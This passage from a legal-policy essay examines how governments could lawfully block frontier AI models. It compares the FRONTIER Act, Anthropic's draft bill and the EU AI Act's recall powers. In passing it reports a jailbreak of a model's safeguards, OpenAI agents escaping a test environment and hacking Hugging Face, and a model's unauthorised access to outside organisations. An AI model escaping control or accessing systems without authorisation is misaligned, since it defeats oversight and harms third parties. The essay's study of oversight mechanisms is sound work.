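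A Cato Institute commentary, published in June 2026, days after the government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rejects this division and argues that AI tools are speech. In its view, a model represents its developer's choices and gives users countless ways to express themselves, so one official's order threatened the speech of both developers and users.

The functional argument seems stronger for weights than for a hosted service. A ban on publishing weights restricts a file that functions as a machine. The June order, in practice, stopped millions of people from asking questions and reading answers, and American law protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. But when a model breaks into a network on a user's instruction, the break-in is an act rather than an expression of opinion, even though the model's commands are text.

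If a court found that a restriction affected protected speech, the outcome would depend heavily on how the legislature had described the danger. A ground such as "instructions for making a pathogen" refers to content, so it would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think some AI rules could pass. They point to Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), where the Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills without requiring proof that an attack was near. A short list of grave harms would be easier to defend as narrow than "national security" would. The Cato commentary opposes most AI regulation but takes a similar position, arguing that compliance rules should suppress no content beyond "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms".

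### The European rule on permits

EU law reaches a similar requirement through the treaty freedoms, such as moving capital and providing services across borders, rather than through free speech. It treats a permit requirement as a restriction on these freedoms that a member state must justify. *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris and Scientology International Reserves Trust* (2000) concerned a French law requiring authorisation for foreign investments that threatened public policy or public security. The European Court of Justice accepted that a state may need to act beforehand, because capital is hard to identify and block once it has entered the country. This reasoning applies even more strongly to published model weights. But the Court held that the law breached the principle of legal certainty because it gave investors no indication of when they needed permission.

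The European Court of Justice stated the rule most fully a year later, in *Asociación Profesional de Empresas Navieras de Líneas Regulares (Analir) and Others* (2001). Spain required shipping companies to get authorisation before running regular services to its islands. The Court allowed this only if Spain could show a real public need that the market would not meet, and only if a lighter measure, such as a declaration after the fact, would not be enough. The scheme also had to rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that companies knew in advance, and anyone affected had to have a legal remedy. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006) turned much of this into legislation for service businesses. It requires their permits to depend on criteria that are clear, unambiguous, objective and public in advance, unless another EU law governs the matter.

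In two judgments of 4 June 2002, the European Court of Justice applied the rule to government vetoes. France had kept the power to approve large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, with no stated limit except the protection of the "national interest". The Court held that this discretion went well beyond what France needed to secure its oil supplies. But in *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (2002), the Court upheld Belgium's power to veto the sale of gas pipelines and other strategic assets if a sale harmed "the national interest in the energy sector".

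The two phrases are nearly the same, so the wording of the ground cannot explain the results. In Belgium the companies were free to act unless the minister objected within a short period. The veto covered only particular assets and decisions, and the minister had to give formal reasons that a court could review. The Court also rejected an argument that precise technical standards for the whole industry would have been less restrictive, because it thought they might restrict companies more than a veto confined to specific situations. A legislature could take the same view of AI and prefer a narrow power to object over detailed rules that every developer must follow.

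These cases constrain national authorities that restrict a treaty freedom. They do not give every AI developer a general right to precise criteria.

### How vague words reopen a closed list

Birmingham's ordinance was formally a closed list of eight grounds, and the Commission could not lawfully use a ninth. But two of the grounds, "welfare" and "convenience", were broad enough to cover anything. Four years after the march, Alabama's highest court reinterpreted the ordinance as a neutral traffic rule. The US Supreme Court called this a "remarkable job of plastic surgery" and looked at what officials had actually done in 1963, when a city commissioner refused a permit and promised to "picket you over to the City Jail". Similarly, a later, narrower reading of a statute would do little for a developer that had already lost its launch and its customers.

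In Analir, an EU regulation allowed states to impose requirements on only seven matters, including frequency, rates and "capacity to provide the service". Spain also required shipping companies to have no unpaid tax or social security debts. The Court admitted that the list did not mention debts, but allowed the condition under "capacity" because unpaid taxes may be a sign that a company will fail. That reading is sensible, but an AI agency could read "loss of control" just as broadly. It could reason that a developer short of money will neglect its safeguards, and then examine the company's accounts, its investors and eventually its choice of customers.

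Words about time are just as open to interpretation. The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is hardly more precise. An official could call almost any risk impending if it grows the longer people use the model.

Drafters can replace an adjective with a number, a comparison with existing models, or a named test. Weil and colleagues point out that computing power is a clear measure, hard to evade and strongly correlated with advanced capabilities. Direct measures of capability track danger even more closely, but they are harder to define and carry out. But an exact threshold in the wrong place will predictably let dangerous models through and stop harmless ones. The statute will probably still need some words that call for judgement, which makes written reasons and outside review more important.

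### Dangers that are not on the list

The main weakness of a closed list is that the legislature may have left something out, as Larch's ability to speed up AI research shows. Even lists drawn up weeks apart differ. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals from June, covered four categories of catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026): biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated AI development. The FRONTIER Act, dated July, has no category for AI-accelerated AI development, although its ground for models that evade control might cover some of the consequences.

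Even when a risk is on the list, a high minimum for harm can prevent action on early signs of it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, observes that the government would receive reports of many incidents that hurt nobody, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but could "only act on large events". One remedy is to match the decision to the strength of the evidence, so that a warning sign justifies a short delay for testing and only a proven catastrophic risk justifies a block.

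The objection became a political dispute in October 2026, after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A closed list can have that effect if it replaces broader powers, such as the June export controls, and leaves no legal power to address the dangers it omits.

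An open standard helps against a danger the legislature has not yet listed only if an official has recognised that danger. The practical problem is therefore how to add newly recognised dangers to the list quickly.

The most direct answer is amendment by rule, in which the legislature lets an agency add or adjust grounds by regulation after public notice and comment. The list stays closed at any given moment, and developers can see changes coming. Because an agency might use this power to expand its own reach, Weil and colleagues recommend a purpose clause, which might limit updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named harm. Requiring an independent body's consent would be safer still, since the agency gains power from each ground it adds. The FRONTIER Act's updating power is much narrower. An official can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue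 and spending, which can remove models from the law's coverage, but cannot lower them or add a risk.

Regular reviews make it less likely that an outdated list will stay in force through neglect. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of one of its thresholds every two years, which is slow for an industry in which Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos Preview within a year. Weil and colleagues would schedule reviews predictably but also allow urgent changes between them.

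Expiry dates put more pressure on the legislature, because a ground lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. But if the legislature is deadlocked over something else, the power to stop a model that can design pathogens could lapse too. Giving each ground its own date would limit how many lapse during a deadlock.

All of these take months at best, so there is a case for a narrow temporary ground that covers a serious danger not yet on the list. The FRONTIER Act provides for a different measure, a provisional order that the Commerce Secretary could issue on a preliminary determination, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That order lowers the standard of proof for a risk the bill already lists. A temporary ground would instead temporarily extend the list, and it should keep the other requirements on the size of harm, the causal link, the proof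 and the search for a milder measure.

Even so, the temporary ground is the part of the scheme most open to abuse. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a 30-day temporary ground could have covered all of it. To stop officials from using this ground as "national security" under another name, the statute could require them to describe the new danger in writing on the first day and propose a permanent rule before the order expires. It could also bar a second order on the same danger unless that rule has taken effect.

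## What two American bills would let the government block

Two bills written in 2026 would give the US government explicit power to stop a frontier model, and both tie that power to a list of catastrophic dangers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic wrote the other, a draft that it was circulating privately in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. The lists are similar and the minimum level of harm is the same. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department persuade a federal judge.

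Neither bill is law. In late October Stanciuc still described the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Nobody appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft as a bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing their own bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about risk and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

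### Where the two texts came from

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities persuaded her. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the discussion draft they released in June would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk.

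Anthropic's draft grew out of proposals that the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws, because rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, which he modeled on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model with "unacceptable risks", but only on those four grounds and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

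The October draft kept the protection but narrowed the government's power to block a release. A developer could release its model unless the government convinced a judge to stop it, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA before it can sell a new design. The draft also replaced the "unacceptable" standard with an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The reported grounds for a block do not include automated AI research, although Hashim says other provisions in the draft address it.

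OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework puts more weight on testing, disclosure and government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", and objects that all four rely on methods that do not yet exist. A procurement gate, in the ordinary sense of the term, controls what the government buys. It can put commercial pressure on a developer, but the developer can still release the model to everyone else.

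### The two lists compared

The table compares the US House of Representatives text with Anthropic's draft. The terms of Anthropic's draft are taken from Novara Media's report, *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (Stanciuc and Hashim, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | For emergency orders, any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers |
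| Listed dangers | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model escaping its developer's control |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The same |
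| Timing | "Present or impending" risk | Imminent risk |
| Milder measures | The Secretary may act even if the developer could fix the problem | No block if an alternative could prevent the catastrophe |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition |
| Changes to the list | Only by Congress | Only by Congress |

The threshold for harm is exact, but only some harm counts towards it. In the FRONTIER Act, property damage does not include a fall in the value of shares, so a cyberattack that cut a bank's market value by $5 billion would not qualify on that basis alone. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if a model helped 60 people commit 60 unconnected murders, the deaths would not be counted together. The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by deception, and they count only when the model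 acts without meaningful human oversight. A fraud that a person directs closely therefore falls outside this ground, however much money is stolen.

Both bills use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" without specifying a probability, so it could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. An official and a developer could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether this ground for blocking a release applies.

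The word "imminent" is even less settled. In the FRONTIER Act, the phrase "present or impending" grammatically describes the risk, not the catastrophe. A model that gives usable help with a pathogen creates a risk on the day of its release, even if an attack would take years to prepare, so on this reading the requirement adds almost nothing. Judges usually assume that each word in a statute has some effect, so a court might reject this reading and hold that the catastrophe itself must be near. The choice could decide whether the Secretary may stop the publication of weights that carry a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in three years.

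### What counts as an acceptable risk

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act adds a looser test. It applies to very large developers, defined as those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each must hire a licensed third-party evaluator, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

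Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 2 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths. An evaluator who values each life at $10 million would put the expected harm at $2 billion (0.02 × 10,000 × $10 million) and pass the model. Another might count only $1 billion of the benefits, because rival models would deliver most of them anyway, and fail it. The Act otherwise relies on a list, but this test is an open standard that does not specify which benefits count, whether they include company profits or military advantage, or how to compare money with lives.

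The security repairs made with Mythos Preview are a reason to weigh benefits somewhere in the process. But the test allows a useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, and the developer will usually know far more than the evaluator about the benefits it claims.

The weighing affects only the evaluator's work. If a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Secretary's power under section 8 depends only on the imminent catastrophic risk, not on benefits. He could therefore stop the model in the example even if it passed its evaluation and was never referred to him. He could also receive a referral and do nothing, because section 8 says he "may" issue an order.

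### The emergency order

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order suspending or restricting a model's development or its use inside the company, as well as its deployment. The Secretary could limit the order to particular people, uses or channels of access, or make it apply only while specified safeguards are missing. That would allow a restricted release like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

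The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless he states in writing why there is no time. The provisional order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, he must hand over the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order, but he chooses the hearing officer, if there is one.

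A final order requires a full written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding on current facts each time. Each order, provisional or final, must state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Congressional committees receive a copy within three days. The Secretary publishes only final orders, with redactions.

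If the department has published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding. The department can avoid this duty by not publishing any. The bill also creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, must consult, and can overrule. Nobody outside the department has to agree before an order takes effect.

Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge to an order, and it can set aside a final order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The judge considers whether the Secretary's reasoning is sound and does not decide the question afresh. No court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on a claim that the Act or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, a developer may lose 45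 days of business without any judge considering whether the evidence justified the order.

### A judge in place of the Secretary

Under Anthropic's draft, a court would make the first decision. The Commerce Department would petition it with its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's conclusions. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public.

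A judge makes the decision instead of the agency that wants the block, which protects against pretext. An official who privately wanted to punish a developer would have to present evidence of some other reason for the block, and the developer could contest that evidence before a judge the government cannot dismiss. The drawback is that a judge with no laboratory has to settle questions such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Because the judge decides "without deference," even a careful assessment by government scientists would carry only as much weight as the judge chose to give it.

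The draft instructs the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The judge would still know about that harm, because the department must prove a catastrophic risk to win. But the threshold is the same for a risk of 51 serious injuries as for a risk of a pandemic, and the draft gives the judge no reason to treat the two differently when weighing the harm of a block.

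### The June jailbreak under each text

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could probably have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June with a provisional order, citing the danger that it would help with a cyber weapon. He would have needed only a preliminary determination, and he could have skipped advance notice by explaining in writing why he had no time to give it. The order could have singled out foreign nationals, as his letter did.

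He would have had to tell Anthropic more. The order would have described the danger "with reasonable particularity", any available fix, and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. That would have forced him to choose among the explanations officials gave at the time: the jailbreak, links between customers and China, and the need to secure the government's own computers. Congressional committees would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote to ask for reasons.

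The export controls lasted 18 days, within the 45-day limit. Lutnick could have ended a provisional order on 30 June, just as he ended them, and no court would have ruled on the merits.

A final order would have been harder to justify. If the flaws in the demonstration were as minor as Anthropic said, they were far from causing $1 billion in damage. The department could have argued that the jailbreak was a warning, because a better one might unlock a model able to attack major operating systems. But according to Anthropic, the department's own testers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong.

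The parties would also have disagreed about whether the capabilities of other models matter. The weapons ground covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and anyone could get similar help from GPT-5.5. A separate exclusion covers information that people can find elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". The department could argue that this exclusion shows Congress meant to disregard rival models throughout. Anthropic could reply that the exclusion concerns information, whereas the weapons ground concerns assistance and has no such limit. The wording supports either argument, and the answer would decide many cases because competing laboratories often reach the same capability within months of each other.

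Under Anthropic's draft, the block would probably have failed. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and a judge who didn't have to defer to the government would have wanted more. The company could have offered to build a better filter as an alternative to a shutdown, and it did build one within weeks. The judge would also have had to weigh the harm to millions of users. A confidential demonstration of a much worse attack might have changed the result, but the government has never published one.

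All of this assumes that Lutnick would have had to use the new procedure. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would bar any federal official, including the President, from limiting a frontier model by any other means "on the ground that" it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to have an unauthorised restriction declared unenforceable. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed on that ground. Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence uses and emerging technology, which the department could say are different concerns. Anthropic would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. White House adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled a "cyber weapon", which would have helped Anthropic prove this.

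An official who gives a reason outside the list may therefore avoid its limits. The clause works best against officials who openly say they fear a catastrophe and worst against those with an unrelated motive. A broader clause could cover every restriction on releasing a model, whatever the reason, but it would need exceptions for ordinary laws such as those on fraud, privacy and sanctions.

The same problem affects Anthropic's draft. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency or official from suspending a model. But *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as writing that the proposed power does not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both descriptions can be true if the bar applies only to suspensions for catastrophic risk. In that case,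 Lutnick might have sent the same letter under the draft, and its court procedure would not have protected anyone in June.

FRONTIER's clause might have helped OpenAI a little more. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a deployment, which is broad enough to include the government's request to restrict GPT-5.6. A court could declare such a request unenforceable, but a request already has no legal force.

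### Whether the draft protects dangerous models

Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft made a dangerous model harder to stop, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly bar them from doing so. According to Hashim, Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than it is under existing law. Novara Media reported that Mowshowitz told his readers the country would be safer if legislators did nothing.

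Critics also objected that the draft could not adapt. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the states would lose much of their power to act, so any improvement would have to come from Congress. Hashim contrasted this with a recent prediction by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within about a year. Amodei opens his essay by complaining that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers is equally fixed, but the Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks every year and can revise them.

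Cimino replied that Anthropic would rewrite the provisions on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He defended a "meaningful standard" for blocking as a guard against abuse, but agreed that it must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He offered to discuss the blocking standard and the thresholds further, but proposed no specific change to either. No revised text appears to have become public since.

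California's law gives less support for these thresholds than it seems to, because it uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide what developers must plan for, disclose and report. If the figures are too high, California misses some information, but a law on blocking would leave a dangerous model in use. This objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures.

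The harder disagreement is about how quickly the government can act. Mowshowitz argues that it has to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with AI are permanent. Cimino compared the draft with the law on urgent dangers at work, under which the government also goes to court. Mowshowitz replied that a judge in those cases can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic's draft clearly allowed the same thing, it would answer much of the objection, because a judge could halt a model for a few days on thin evidence and hold a full hearing before extending the order. Otherwise, a developer could publish the model's weights while the case was still being argued, and the judge's order would come too late.

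### The case against any gate

Some critics reject both bills because they expect officials to misuse any power over releases or large companies to capture it. Sacks had fought licensing because he expected such capture. FRONTIER reduces that risk by sparing smaller developers the cost of evaluations, but does not eliminate it. Anyone, including a competitor, could prompt an investigation by confidentially reporting a safety incident at another laboratory. The largest companies would also have the most influence over how evaluators estimate benefits. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs.

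The argument about abuse draws directly on the events of June. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the order was connected to the Department of War's decision in February to label the company a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic was contesting that label in court when it published its June proposals. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the export controls. But the power to block a company's main product would give an official an effective way to win an unrelated dispute, even if the official only mentioned the power and never used it.

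Legal safeguards also help only companies that are willing to use them. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, observes that Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government rather than challenge the controls in court. This made commercial sense because the models came back in under three weeks, and a lawsuit could have taken far longer. A developer facing a 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act would have similar reasons not to sue. If companies rarely sue, the statutory list will restrain officials much less than its wording suggests.

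These are good reasons to distrust a government power to block releases, but rejecting the bills would not remove the power the government already has. In June the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that Anthropic should have felt free, based on the order, to release Fable 5 without explicit approval. The Commerce Department stopped the model three days later under a law written for exports. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes AI regulation, saw few signs of a reasoned or transparent process and concluded that Congress should pass a framework. Mowshowitz, who wants a stronger power to block, also prefers a formal mechanism that can be challenged quickly to the ad hoc one the government used.

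A new statute could still make matters worse if it created a power to block models but still let officials use export controls to do so. Officials would then have two ways to stop a release and could choose the one with fewer conditions.

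## Powers to stop a model in the European Union and Britain

Neither American bill has passed, but the European Union (EU) has a statute, the 2024 AI Act, that lets officials take a frontier model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, examines frontier models with the companies' agreement and cannot stop a release.

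### Which models pose a systemic risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51, as enacted, presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and its number of business users, so stopping a training run early does not guarantee that a developer avoids the rules. The Commission may also move the threshold in either direction, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its threshold.

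Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk comes from the special capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

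The definition is formally a list, but its last item could cover almost any serious social harm. It sets no number of deaths, no probability and no comparison with existing models. A model that discriminated against job applicants at thousands of companies might pose a systemic risk, though neither American bill would let the government block it. The breadth also has advantages. A closed list of three dangers did not cover Larch, the invented model that greatly sped up the building of more powerful AI, but the Commission could plausibly call that ability a foreseeable threat to public safety.

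### From an alert to a recall

The Act's scientific panel is the part of the arrangement that most resembles an independent commission. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts to the panel and describes it as an advisory body. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires the votes of at least a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of the 60. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

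The Commission then "may" use its powers, after informing a board of member state representatives. It does not have to, even if all 60 experts voted for the alert.

The panel has no power to demand documents. According to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can send the Commission a reasoned request, which the Commission "may" pass on to the developer. The Commission can also evaluate the model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The Commission may choose panel members as those experts, but the panel cannot start an evaluation alone.

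| Step | Condition for taking it | What the panel can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Issue it by majority vote |
| Information request (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance or for the panel's work | Ask the Commission to send one |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | A need to check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Prompt one with an alert |
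| Mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | Advise |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Advise |

The last two rows show an oddity: read literally, the Act sets its loosest condition for its harshest measure. To require a better filter because of a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern. To remove the model from the market, it needs only to find this "necessary and appropriate", according to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*.

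A court would probably read the clause more narrowly. A measure must be necessary for some purpose, and the surrounding provisions concern compliance with the Act and systemic risk. EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, and the courts can annul a decision that uses a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. If officials withdrew Larch to give a European rival time to catch up, they would struggle to explain how this served the Act's purposes. But the developer might have to go to court to establish the narrower reading, and its model could be off the market in the meantime. A national ministry that made permits depend on such a vague phrase could breach the EU rule on authorisation schemes, but that rule does not govern the Commission.

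The procedure protects companies more than the wording of the ground does. Article 94 applies rights from EU product law, under which officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. In June, the US government gave Anthropic neither the exact grounds nor that much time to respond.

A developer can be fined for ignoring what Article 93 calls a "request". Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

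The AI Office, which handles these cases within the Commission, may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This gives a negotiated settlement a legal form, which Anthropic's promises to the US government over Fable 5 appear to have lacked.

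The Act doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A recall comes after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

### Who makes the decision

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency, so its decisions are legally the Commission's. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those obligations and defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission.

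One argument for an independent body is that the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, proposes legislation and promotes Europe's own AI industry. American companies build many of the models it might recall, so it could hold back to avoid a trade dispute, or threaten a recall to gain an advantage in one. An independent body would have fewer reasons to do either. The scientific panel gives some protection against a failure to act, because an alert makes it harder for officials to claim that they did not know of a danger. It gives much less protection against an unjustified recall, since the Commission can act without an alert and against the panel's advice.

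Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that the Commission is already independent of national governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from them. The European Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, which gives elected politicians some control over a decision that could affect millions of users. A new agency would need years to hire staff. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and splitting them between two bodies would not help.

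EU constitutional law is a further obstacle, because the European Court of Justice held in Meroni v High Authority (1958) that an EU institution may not hand wide discretionary powers to an outside body. The Court applied this rule more flexibly in 2014, when Britain challenged the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the legislation let the agency act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately.

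Under these judgments, a power to recall any model where "necessary and appropriate" would be hard to transfer to an independent agency. The legislature would first have to write tighter conditions, so in EU law the case for an independent decision-maker and the case for closed criteria largely depend on each other.

Smaller reforms would leave the Office where it is. For example, the Act could require the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it declines to act on an alert, or to consult the panel before any recall. These changes would make the Commission's conflicts of interest easier to detect but would not remove them.

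### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers during a dispute about runaway AI agents. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

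The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

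On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier's remark suggests that officials regard a recall as a last resort, but the remark does not bind the Commission as a condition in the Act would.

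In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with the attack on Hugging Face and with an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient.

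Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents were in a testing environment when they escaped, so the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply to them. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's computers is no longer a test, or that the same model was already on sale in the EU. If the exemption does apply, the EU's powers begin too late to deal with a model that escapes before its developer has released it, which is one of the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

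The Commission appears not to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. Four months is a short time in which to judge the arrangement. Information requests are a sensible first step, but they test only the least controversial of the new powers. No court has yet had to decide what "necessary and appropriate" means.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The official consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 93, and the powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

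### What British MPs found missing

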